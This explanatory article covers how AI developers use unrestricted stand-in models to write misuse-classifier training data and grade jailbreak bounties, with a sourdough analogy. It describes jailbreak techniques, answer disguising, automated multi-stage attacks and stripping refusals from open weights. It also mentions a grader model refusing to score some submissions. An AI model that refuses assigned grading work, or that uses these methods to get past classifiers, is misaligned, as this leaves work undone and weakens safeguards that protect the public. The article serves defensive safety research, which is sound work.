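# Using Unrestricted AI Models to Train Misuse Classifiers and Grade Jailbreaks

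## What is a stand-in model, and why do misuse classifiers need one?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can answer detailed questions about chemistry, biology and computer security. A few of those answers could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, so developers place filters around their models. One such filter is a misuse classifier, a separate model that reads prompts, answers or both and blocks those in a forbidden category. The deployed model it protects is called the guarded model.

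Training a misuse classifier takes many examples of the text it should block, which a guarded model refuses to write. Developers can instead use a stand-in model, which answers dangerous questions. It stands in for the tool a real misuser might have, or for a stronger model that nobody has built yet. It can write training data for the classifier, as well as reference answers that developers use to judge whether an attack got anything dangerous out of the guarded model. Anthropic described both uses in research papers from January 2025 and January 2026.

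### How developers protect a deployed model

Developers build the first protection against misuse into the model itself. They train the model on a very large body of text, then train it again to behave as an assistant. The second stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down certain requests. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, according to its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post for general readers.

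Refusal training is known to be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts or series of prompts that get a guarded model to give an answer it should withhold. Some jailbreaks use very long prompts, and others change the style of the writing. When Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had refusal training but no classifiers, 86% succeeded. The set included many of the most effective attacks then known, so casual attempts would presumably succeed less often. Still, a developer could hardly rely on refusal training alone to safeguard against weapons misuse.

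Classifiers add a layer of protection outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of them, one for the prompt and one for the answer. The output classifier scores the answer as the guarded model produces it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a gap in this arrangement: attackers had found ways to make the model disguise its answers, and a disguised answer can look harmless to a classifier that never sees the prompt. The replacement classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. To save money, a cheaper check runs first. This check is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers the guarded model produces internally. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the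 larger classifier. Anthropic's summary of the system explains that the first stage can make more mistakes because the larger classifier checks whatever it flags, so a flag doesn't lead directly to a refusal.

The company's current products show how separable these filters are from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when a Fable user's request trips a classifier, another Claude model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

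Classifiers also block some harmless exchanges, and developers work hard to lower the share they block, called the false-positive rate. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, while the company described the safeguards as equally robust. If both claims hold, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. A classifier therefore has to learn which exchanges fall just outside the forbidden category as well as which fall inside it.

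### Which attacks matter most

A red-teamer attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Some developers run bounty programmes that pay red-teamers for successful jailbreaks, with larger payments for more serious ones. Seriousness means uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's ability to cause harm. An answer that repeats a school textbook provides very little uplift.

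Sharma and colleagues set out three conditions for a model to give a non-expert significant uplift. The information must be reliably accurate, because a non-expert cannot check it. The model must help with the vast majority of the separate questions on which the person needs guidance. Its answers must also be detailed and specific, not just general knowledge. A jailbreak that works on only one question falls well short of these conditions, so Sharma and colleagues concentrate on the universal jailbreak, a single attack strategy that works on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a domain. They write that such a strategy in effect turns the model into a version of itself without safeguards.

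To tell whether an attack has removed a model's safeguards, we need to know roughly how the model would answer without them.

Anthropic has since made uplift and universality two of the four measures in its severity scale for jailbreaks. The other two are the human effort needed to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The scale appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and safeguards).

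### Why forbidden answers are scarce

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained on more data withstood attacks substantially better. Harmless examples are easy to get; for its 2025 system, Anthropic had a contractor produce a set of benign queries.

Forbidden answers are hard to collect from real user traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic gives the same figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which makes sense only if a negligible share of the flagged queries were real misuse. The count excludes any misuse the system missed, but a developer who relied on real misusers for examples would still wait a long time for them, and would get each one only after the misuse that the classifier was meant to prevent.

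Experts could write the answers by hand. This is slow, and it asks scarce specialists to spend their days composing weapons advice. (Machine-written answers need locking away too. What a stand-in saves is the specialists' time.)

Jailbreaks tend to damage the answers they obtain, so a developer that jailbroke its own guarded model would get answers of uneven quality. These would make doubtful training data and an even worse standard for judging other people's jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Its accuracy was 74.2% without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Both attacks broke up the request and disguised the answer, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find others that reduce accuracy less.

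Grading jailbreaks also requires an example of a full answer, which the guarded model will not write. When someone claims a bounty, the developer must decide whether the answer they submitted is full enough to be dangerous. The developer can't follow the instructions to see if they work, so it needs to know what a full answer looks like.

Refusal training can interfere with a model's work even when the model only has to read. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude and used Claude as the grader, a language model that scores answers against a standard. The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one of the eight questions. The effect was small, as Anthropic calculated that running the grader again would have changed the results for 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic suggested several remedies, including a grader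 without refusal training.

### Where stand-ins come from

A helpful-only model is a version of a developer's model that has gone through assistant training without the part that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. It is the closest available substitute for the fully trained model because the two share most of their training and presumably most of their knowledge. In a test reported in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the helpful-only version attempted a set of tasks in running a covert influence campaign and did them poorly. The fully trained version refused the tasks, so its score would not have measured its ability.

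The label "helpful-only" is imprecise. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the helpful-only version as one without any safeguards. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training", which suggests that some safety training remained. Helpful-only models also sometimes refuse requests. In biology tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic saw the helpful-only version occasionally refuse or underperform on a small fraction of tasks. Sharma and colleagues likewise added a step to filter refusals out of the text their helpful-only model had written. The label also doesn't mean that a model's answers are correct.

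Mythos lacks certain classifiers, but it has had refusal training, and in Anthropic's tests it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It is easy to mistake for a helpful-only model because Anthropic in places describes it as having no safeguards.

Access to the helpful-only version is limited. Anthropic's staff use it, and Anthropic states that outside evaluators may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Specialists in chemical and biological defence used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to assess its dangers. Customers get Fable or, if they pass the checks, Mythos.

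People outside the large companies can instead use an openly released model with its refusals removed. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and alter it. Refusal training is stored in those weights, so a person who can change them can also undo it, and other people's altered copies are available for download. The developer's classifiers do not protect these copies, because they run on the developer's servers and are not released with the weights. Criminals can use the same altered models as academic researchers, which makes such a model a somewhat realistic stand-in for a misuser's tool. But it may contain less knowledge than the guarded model, in which case its answers understate what a successful jailbreak could extract.

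A knowledge-injected model is given extra hazardous knowledge, either by further training on specialist material or by retrieval, where the system looks up documents while it composes an answer. It has to start as a model that already complies, because extra knowledge would not stop a model from refusing. It is meant to approximate a misuser with specialist sources, or a future model that knows more than present ones. Few organisations outside AI developers and government laboratories could responsibly hold both the compliant model and the hazardous material needed to build one. In a milder version, the specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 generally had web search and research tools alongside the helpful-only model, though they were measuring the model's abilities, not producing data for a classifier.

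### The two jobs

To illustrate both jobs, suppose a developer decided that its assistant must never teach anyone to bake sourdough. It would first write a constitution, which here means a list of forbidden and permitted content categories that it uses to generate classifier training data. The constitution would forbid baking instructions but permit the history of bread, advice on storing a loaf and directions to the nearest bakery.

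The developer now needs thousands of sample exchanges. Its guarded model can write the ones about history and storage but refuses the rest. The stand-in writes all of them, including direct and indirect requests for a recipe, each answered with a complete recipe, and harmless questions about bread with harmless answers. Each text is labeled by the category that prompted it. The developer adds various disguises to the samples and trains the classifier on them. The classifier should then be able to tell a recipe from harmless discussion of bread.

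The developer then gives the system to red-teamers, and one reports that her jailbreak worked. The guarded model told her to mix flour, water and salt with some starter, let the dough rise and bake it until brown. Someone who has never baked could not tell whether this reveals the secret, and would struggle to make a good loaf from it. To judge the claim, the developer asks the stand-in the same question several times and keeps the results as reference answers. These explain how to keep a starter alive, how much water to use, how to recognise dough that has risen enough and how hot the oven should be. The developer uses them to write a rubric, a list of topics worth one point each, and the grader checks how many the red-teamer's answer covers. Her answer outlines the recipe but includes hardly any of these details, so it scores low and she is not paid.

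If the stand-in model always answers a harmful request with the same method, the classifier may see no examples of other methods in training. A jailbreak that extracts an excellent answer using a different method may also lose points for leaving out parts of the stand-in's method.

### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic's first paper describes both jobs. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model to write questions across the categories of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. They also gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, had it invent new attacks, and added those to the training data. To grade jailbreaks, they based their rubrics on answers from helpful-only models and counted the answer a red-teamer obtained as a success if it earned at least half the score of an average helpful-only answer. Payments depended on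 this comparison, and the programme offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak report and paid out $95,000 in all.

The blog post that accompanied the paper is vaguer about which model generated the prompts and answers. Anthropic writes there that it generated them "with the help of Claude", which a reader could easily take to mean the ordinary product. But it clearly states that the grader in the public demonstration compared each submission with the output of an internal model without any safeguards.

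In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues say they trained their classifiers on synthetic data following Sharma and colleagues' earlier paper, which implies that a helpful-only model wrote the data, though they don't name one. They say their reference answers came from "models without safeguards", and they again set the threshold at half the score. The top bounties were $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

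More recent documents give less detail. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it modelled its cybersecurity classifiers on the constitutional ones. The company "sourced a dataset of violative cyber exchanges", altered the samples to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and added attacks from automated red-teamers. In describing these safeguards, Anthropic does not disclose who or what wrote the original exchanges. A helpful-only model may have written them, but the wording fits contractors or real traffic equally well. The same card does describe using a helpful-only model as an automated attacker, which plays a human red-teamer and gets 400 calls to the guarded model to try to break it. For chemical and biological risks, the card's summary lists real-time classifiers among the protections without describing their training.

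All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, so it doesn't show how OpenAI or Google obtains its training data. Cunningham and colleagues quote the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 on a biology safeguard that also works in two stages, starting with a fast classifier that decides whether the content concerns biology at all. The quote describes how OpenAI's system sorts traffic but doesn't show whether a stand-in wrote the training examples.

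## How do a stand-in's answers become training data?

In the pipeline that Sharma and colleagues describe, a training text is labeled forbidden or permitted mostly according to the instruction used to generate it. If the developer asks a helpful-only model for a forbidden answer, the response normally enters the training set labeled as forbidden, and the paper doesn't mention an expert reading it first. Labeling this way takes little effort, so the pipeline can produce many labeled texts. But a model doesn't always write what the instruction asked for, and several steps in the pipeline are meant to catch these mismatches.

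Sharma and colleagues held back some details to protect the system. Later projects that reuse the method fill in a few of them.

### Writing the constitution

The process starts with the constitution. The one Sharma and colleagues published on chemical weapons fits on two pages. The half on forbidden content covers obtaining, making, preparing and using the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly, and evading the controls on buying them.

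The permitted half is much longer. It lists ordinary chemistry, such as that of baking, soap and school experiments, and everyday subjects, such as gardening and making a sandwich. It also lists crimes, including counterfeiting money and running phishing scams. These crimes count as permitted only because a chemical-weapons classifier isn't meant to block them. Other protections have to deal with them.

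Some of the everyday entries, such as "Purification of natural gas" and "Ordering a product on Amazon", use words from the forbidden half in innocent settings. This is presumably so that the classifier doesn't learn to react to a word like "purification" on its own.

Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication with the guarded model, whatever the subject. It would block even someone who taught the model a secret alphabet to plan a surprise party. The rule is broad, but it made up for a limitation of the 2025 output classifier, which never saw the prompt and so couldn't read a private code.

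Because the constitution is in plain language, a developer can change what the classifier blocks by editing a list and generating new data. To reduce false positives, Sharma and colleagues looked for harmless topics that the classifier kept blocking, added them to the permitted half and trained again. This helped in preliminary experiments, though they give no figures.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an openly released classifier that the company Astroware AI built with the same method, divides its constitution into 2,940 subcategories across 46 policy areas. The report argues that a model asked for examples of a broad category returns a few stock cases, while narrow subcategories make it cover more of the category. A narrow category also has an obvious harmless counterpart. For "how to time the second rise", it might be "how to tell whether a shop's loaf rose properly", but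 it is hard to name one for "baking" as a whole.

### Writing the exchanges

Once the constitution is written, a helpful-only model writes the questions and answers. The classifier that reads answers needs both harmful and harmless examples, because it has to judge what the guarded model wrote. A request for a sourdough recipe can produce a full recipe or a paragraph about why people love sourdough, and only the recipe should trigger the classifier.

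Next, another language model is prompted to find and remove accidental refusals. For example, the stand-in might respond to a request for the recipe by politely declining and suggesting a bakery instead. If that answer stayed in the data, it would count as forbidden text, and a classifier that saw enough such examples could learn to block the polite refusals that the guarded model should produce. Sharma and colleagues report that off-topic answers can also do damage, and call it crucial to filter out both.

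*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one early version of Anthropic's training set held about 70,000 prompts, all written by Claude 3.5 models. Half were attempts to get information about making biological weapons, and half were harmless. The guarded models in the 2025 experiments also belonged to the Claude 3.5 family, so the data would probably contain little about any subject on which the whole family had limited knowledge.

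### Where a wrong label comes from

A refusal filter doesn't check whether an answer fits its label. Suppose the developer asks the stand-in for a forbidden answer about baking and gets a harmless one about sourdough. Because the answer isn't a refusal, it can pass the filter and keep its forbidden label. Each such example pushes the classifier towards blocking people who ask harmless questions about bread.

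The opposite mistake is to label forbidden text as permitted. Suppose the permitted category is the history of bread, and the stand-in writes about a nineteenth-century bakery but includes the quantities, resting times and oven temperature. Because the text is labelled permitted, training pushes the classifier to accept a complete recipe as long as it is in the past tense. *HaloGuard 1.0* addresses this in its generation prompt, which treats a harmful request wrapped in fiction, history or the past tense as a mislabelled jailbreak and rejects it.

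It is hard to say how often such errors happen, but one project has published counts for each stage of its pipeline. For *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) built two sets of labelled conversations, one on computer crime and one on chemical harm, for which they used Sharma and colleagues' constitution. A helpful-only model first invented 10 kinds of user and 200 scenarios, half for a "block" category and half for an "allow" category. The users had to be plausible in either category, so that the classifier couldn't learn to distrust a type of person. The model then wrote up to 15 short conversations for each combination of user, scenario and category. Every answer in the block category complied with the request.

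The model produced 53,333 of a possible 60,000 conversations. Martin and Roger then had Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, grade each one on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether it involved deception or had a legitimate purpose. They compared the grades with each conversation's intended category and used the results to filter out about one in eight, leaving 46,623.

That figure isn't an error rate, because Martin and Roger don't say how many of the discarded conversations had the wrong label and how many were merely unclear, and the grader could also have made mistakes. Part of the loss may also be specific to their design. The count reaches 60,000 only if every scenario ran under both categories, including the one it wasn't written for, and a scenario invented as an attack may be hard to turn into an innocent conversation. Still, a developer who skipped the check would have kept all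 53,333 conversations and treated every label as correct.

Another approach is to generate forbidden and harmless prompts in pairs. For each harmful subcategory, HaloGuard's generator writes one of each, with the same topic and tone and much of the same vocabulary. For example, a forbidden request for the oven temperature that gives sourdough its crust might be paired with a harmless question about why one bakery's crust is so much better than another's. A classifier that relies on the word "crust" will get one of the two wrong.

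Of HaloGuard's roughly 1.26 million training prompts, 48% are these near misses, which are harmless but close to a forbidden category. Another 35% are forbidden, and 17% are ordinary requests. The makers also describe a "judge gate" that limits wrong labels. HaloGuard classifies only prompts, so its makers never needed a dataset of forbidden answers, the most dangerous material in Anthropic's pipeline. However, this also means the classifier can't check what the guarded model writes.

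Anthropic's later work suggests that the boundary still needed attention. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues list improvements they had not yet tried, including targeted synthetic data to teach classifiers the intended boundary.

### Multiplying the data

A helpful-only model writes plain, direct questions, but attackers often don't, so Sharma and colleagues add altered copies of the generated texts. They translate the texts, have a language model paraphrase them, vary the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) and apply known jailbreak techniques. They also combine these changes, so one copy might be a French paraphrase inside a role-play.

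Each copy is meant to keep its original's meaning so that the original's label still applies. If a translation garbles a bread recipe until nobody could bake from it, the label "forbidden" is no longer accurate. Sharma and colleagues describe a check for this, but only for the prompts in their tests. They gave each altered prompt to a helpful-only model and discarded the prompt if the answer no longer overlapped enough with the answer to the unaltered question. Running the same check on training data would mean generating and comparing an extra answer for every copy.

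Harmless texts also need to be altered, for example by translation. If every Welsh example in the training set were forbidden, the classifier could do well in training by blocking all Welsh text. HaloGuard balances its 46 languages across the forbidden and permitted labels for this reason. Sharma and colleagues also augmented both kinds of examples for their bounty system.

Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of alteration generally made the classifiers catch more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. They used only a quarter of their training data in that experiment, so it doesn't show how much the extra alterations would help with the full set.

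Machine-written prompts have another weakness that augmentation may not fix. They tend to be tidy, grammatical and explicit, unlike much of what people type, so a classifier can learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the forbidden content. HaloGuard's makers start from real prompts and have the generator copy their length, tone and phrasing. They also correct for models' tendency to write longer prompts than requested. Martin and Roger simply told their model to include typing errors and some ambiguity.

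Sharma and colleagues also add benign material from outside the synthetic pipeline. Besides the contractor's queries, the bounty system drew on preference data, which developers use to teach assistants which of two answers is better. These texts are labeled harmless because of their source. Some forbidden items might slip in, but probably very few.

### Training on invented attacks

The classifiers in the 2025 bounty programme also trained on attacks that a helpful-only model generated. Sharma and colleagues wanted long attacks that unfold over several messages, which a single request to a model tends not to produce. Their system therefore first outlines an attack in several stages, each describing a message or part of one. It then writes out each stage in full and tries the finished attack on a target model. Successful attacks join a pool of examples that the system can use when writing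 new ones.

Deciding whether an attack had succeeded turned out to be the hard part. At first, helpful-only models judged this by checking whether the target refused and whether its answer was harmful under the definitions the models had been given. Many of the attacks that passed hadn't gotten the target to answer the original question.

In the bread example, an attack might ask for a story about a baker who works through the night. The target writes one that mentions flour on the floorboards and a century-old family jar of starter. A lenient judge might record a success because the target didn't refuse and the story is full of baking, but nobody could use the story to bake a loaf. If the attack is labeled forbidden in the training set, the classifier learns to block stories about bakers.

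When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on every attack that passed the two questions, the classifiers blocked too many harmless prompts. Training on the loosely relevant attacks also lowered performance on automated tests, because these attacks weren't effective jailbreaks and only added noise.

To fix this, they compared each attack's result with a reference answer, which they got by asking a helpful-only model the original question without the attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given the question and both answers, and judged whether the attack's result contained enough of the information in the reference answer. The baker's story fails this test because it lacks the quantities, times and temperatures in the reference recipe. Only attacks that passed could enter the training set.

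The judge's instructions define accuracy as consistency with the reference answer. If the reference recipe called for twice the right amount of salt, an attack that extracted the right amount would score lower on accuracy than one that extracted the same mistake. This matters less for training data than when the same kind of comparison decides a bounty, because the developer loses only one example when an attack is wrongly discarded.

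The surviving attacks were all forbidden texts, so Sharma and colleagues balanced them with a nearly equal number of harmless conversations about the same dangerous subjects, such as one about whether international law bans chemical weapons. The two groups together generally made up less than 2% of any training set that included them.

The reports conflict on whether that small share of data helped. Sharma and colleagues found that it improved the classifiers for the bounty system. They left it out when training their later chemical-weapons classifiers because, in preliminary experiments, the harmless conversations meant to balance the attacks came too close to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier. The two systems used different constitutions, and the paper gives no figures for either finding, so we can't tell whether the attacks themselves were still useful for the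 later classifiers.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues listed automated red-teaming as a future way to improve training data. Anthropic's newer cybersecurity classifiers use it.

### Learning from a whole answer, one token at a time

The pipeline attaches one label to each complete answer, but the output classifier has to act while the guarded model is still writing. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the classifier to predict the whole answer's label after each token, using only the text up to that point.

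In symbols, let $t_{1:T}$ be an answer of $T$ tokens and let $y$ be its label, 1 for forbidden and 0 for permitted. After reading the first $T'$ tokens, the classifier estimates the probability $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ that the complete answer is forbidden. Training adjusts the classifier to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

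The main term is the sum on the right, which adds up a penalty for wrong estimates at every position in the answer. This penalty is the binary cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, which equals $-\log p$ for a forbidden answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a permitted one. If the classifier gives a 0.9 probability that a forbidden answer is forbidden, the penalty is about 0.1, but if it gives 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. Because every position counts, the total is lower when the classifier reaches the right verdict early.

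The term on the left is the standard next-token prediction loss. It keeps training the classifier to model language while the classifier learns its new task, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight.

The classifier can turn its raw score $z$ into a probability in two ways. It can use the score at the current token alone, $\sigma(z_{T'})$, where the function $\sigma$ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, or it can use the highest such value so far. The running maximum fits the real situation better, because once the system has stopped an answer, it can't reverse that decision. But the maximum depends on a single token, so the classifier learns only from that token, and training can become unstable.

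Sharma and colleagues start with the current score and gradually move to the maximum:

$$p = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

The weight $\omega$ begins at 0 and rises steadily until it reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

A label for a whole answer can mislead the classifier about its parts. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about Egyptian bakers, then one gives a harmful recipe and the other moves on to the Romans. The opening is labeled 1 in the first answer and 0 in the second. With the plain score, the combined penalty at each token of the opening is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so the classifier learns to give a harmless paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful.

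The running maximum should reduce this problem. In the answer about the Romans, a score of 0.5 during the opening stays in the maximum and adds a penalty at every later token. A low score during the opening of the answer with the recipe is penalized only until the recipe starts and the score climbs. Training should therefore favor low early scores.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tackle the shared opening more directly when they train their probe, the cheap first-stage check. They give each position its own weight in the loss:

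$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, which keeps one odd word from getting an answer flagged. The symbol $\tau$, which is set to 1, now controls how sharply the weights differ. If the score is −4 in the passage about Egyptian bakers and +4 in the recipe, a token in the recipe counts about 3,000 times as much as one in the opening. The probe therefore gets almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm gets a heavy weight and a large penalty.

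Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested averaging the scores and weighting the loss, separately and together. The probe let through the most attacks with neither change, fewer with either one, and the fewest with both.

A classifier could score well on complete answers and still stop them too late. Sharma and colleagues cut each blocked answer at the point where their output classifier would have stopped it, then had a language model compare the visible part with an answer from a helpful-only model. The visible part already contained harmful information in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the jailbreak attempts.

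The input classifier needs none of this because it has the whole prompt before classifying it. It receives the prompt inside a short description of the task and predicts the next word, which amounts to "harmful" or "not harmful". Sharma and colleagues found that this format was also more accurate than token-by-token scoring for the output classifier, but they kept token-by-token scoring there because it made streaming simpler.

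### What the harmless data contributes

Sharma and colleagues measured the value of the constitution's permitted half by training classifiers without the synthetic harmless data generated from it. These classifiers did much worse, even though they still had a fixed pool of benign examples. Including the synthetic data improved robustness "by over 40%".

Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks because they affect where a developer can set the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives on harmless test prompts below set limits. A classifier that gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions needs a high threshold to stay within those limits, so attacks with middling scores get through. Training it to give those questions low scores allows a lower threshold,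 which blocks more of these attacks.

Robustness in this experiment therefore most likely means the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate, which is what Sharma and colleagues plot in their scaling experiments. They don't say whether the 40% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. A relative gain would raise a 50% catch rate to 70%, for example, while a gain in percentage points would raise it to 90%. Either gain would be large, but the figure isn't a measured fall in successful attacks on a deployed system.

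They then removed the three parts of the permitted half one at a time: harmless chemistry, harmful subjects other than chemistry, and harmless subjects other than chemistry. Each removal reduced performance, especially for the output classifier, but no single part mattered most for both classifiers. A developer therefore needs to keep harmless, unrelated examples, such as those about sandwiches, as well as the near misses.

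### Which model should learn from the data?

A misuse classifier usually starts as an existing language model. The helpful-only model that wrote the training data might seem a natural choice, since it has no strong tendency to refuse and can evidently produce the relevant material.

Sharma and colleagues tested this with three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, keeping the data and training settings the same. The first was the base model, which had learned to predict text but had no assistant training. The second had the usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third had further training to be helpful even when that meant being harmful. The base model made the best input and output classifiers.

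Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistant training leaves a model with its own standard of what counts as harmful, which then competes with the constitution's. For instance, an assistant may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, while a chemical-weapons classifier should ignore most of it. This is plausible for a model trained to be harmless, but it is less obvious why a model trained to help with anything should have the same trouble. They say only that the reasons are likely similar. Their description suggests that the model's helpful-only training came on top of the usual assistant training, so some effects of the earlier training may have survived. The practical advice is still to have the helpful-only model write the examples and to train a base model on them.

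The labels can also come from outside the pipeline. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained the probe for Claude Sonnet 4, they kept the texts but replaced the labels with scores between 0 and 1 from a larger classifier they had built from Claude Sonnet 4. An exchange that only hinted at a recipe might score 0.6, where the pipeline would have labeled it 1. The probe performed about as well with either kind of label. Training it on more than about a quarter of the data brought no further improvement.

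Scores from a larger classifier that has read each text might correct some of the pipeline's mistakes, but any corrections made little difference to the probe. The larger classifier was itself a constitutional classifier, so it had presumably learned from the same kind of synthetic labels. It could smooth over scattered errors, such as an occasional history lesson labeled as a recipe, but it would learn an error that ran through the whole dataset and reproduce it in its scores.

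## Does a classifier trained on this data recognise real attacks?

Classifiers trained on text from a stand-in model have caught most of the attacks in published tests, including attacks written by people. One version also blocked about a quarter of a set of harmless graduate-level chemistry questions. It is hard to say how well these results carry over to ordinary use, because some of the tests resemble the training data and real attacks can look very different from it.

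### How real attacks differ from the training data

A helpful-only model answers a forbidden question openly. If a developer asks it for a sourdough recipe, it gives quantities, times and temperatures in clear prose. A guarded model under attack may give the same recipe as a riddle or in a private vocabulary. It may also get the oven temperature wrong, since attacks like those Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 make a model less accurate. The altered copies in the training data imitate some of the disguises but not the errors, because each copy is supposed to keep its original's meaning.

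The damage can make an answer easier or harder to catch. Sharma and colleagues instruct their input classifier to flag any conversation that is too garbled to understand, so a badly scrambled recipe might stand out more than a clear one. A recipe that replaces each ingredient with an innocent word is harder to catch because it reads like ordinary text.

Real prompts also differ from generated ones because people write them. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared people's answers to everyday questions with answers from twelve language models. The models' answers were about three times as long on average and used a less varied vocabulary. The paper also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step as it predicts a text. For a small Llama model, the median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers,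 2.60 on those of other small models and 7.04 on the human ones. Although these were ordinary answers rather than attacks, they suggest that a single model produces a narrow range of language.

This difference between human and machine writing should matter less for an output classifier, because its inputs are model-written both in training and in use. But the model under attack may write differently from the stand-in that wrote the training text. Researchers call training text "off-policy" when the monitored model did not write it.

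Off-policy text is a particular worry for probes, which read the guarded model's activations. A model computes the same activations for a text whether it is writing or reading it, but if the guarded model would never have written the stand-in's answer, the probe learns from activations that seldom occur in use. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with the synthetic exchanges they had used for their other classifiers, so Sonnet 4 was probably reading text that other models had written.

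### The automated test

Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers with machine-made attacks on ten forbidden questions. They built the attacks by combining published jailbreak techniques, techniques from their own testing of earlier versions, and changes to the text such as translation. They kept a prompt only if it drew a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This avoided crediting the classifiers for blocking prompts too mangled to work on any model, but it also meant that the attacks were selected by how a stand-in model responded to them.

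Some of the disguises also appeared in the training data, so Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts that used only techniques and alterations missing from it. Some of these were entirely new jailbreaks, and some were designed to get past classifiers.

An attack counted as a success if the answer addressed the original question and covered at least a quarter of the topics in helpful-only answers, including at least two harmful ones. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% with refusal training alone to under 5%. No single disguise got answers to all ten questions.

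It isn't entirely clear which attacks these percentages cover. Sharma and colleagues describe the attacks as held out, but Anthropic's blog post gives the test size as 10,000 prompts, and an appendix to the paper reports that the system blocked 96.7% of a set of 10,000. If the percentages describe the larger set, some of its disguises may also have appeared in the training data.

The same test gives some evidence that the synthetic data taught the classifiers something useful. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers, built from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they prompted to act as a classifier without further training. They tried Sonnet with a plain description of the task, with a request to reason before deciding, and with 32 examples from the training data. The trained Haiku classifiers stopped more attacks than any of these and caused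 the smallest increase in refusals on ordinary traffic.

Two features of the test probably make the classifiers look better than they are. Sharma and colleagues set the blocking thresholds on this same jailbreak dataset, so the classifiers were partly tuned to the test. The effect is likely to be small, because they tuned only two thresholds and the dataset held thousands of attacks. The narrow subject matter is a bigger concern. The attacks are all disguised versions of the same ten questions, so a classifier could fail on some other part of the subject without its score falling.

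### New disguises, familiar answers

Sharma and colleagues found that output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on attacks whose disguises had appeared in training, even though one would expect unfamiliar attacks to be harder.

They suggest two reasons. The disguises were new to the input classifier, which reads prompts. The output classifier of 2025 did not read the prompts, and an unfamiliar prompt can produce a familiar answer. For example, if a red-teamer asks for a sourdough recipe in a completely new way and the model responds with a normal recipe, the output classifier has nothing new to classify. So the held-out set was a fair test of whether the input classifier could generalise, but a much weaker test for the output classifier.

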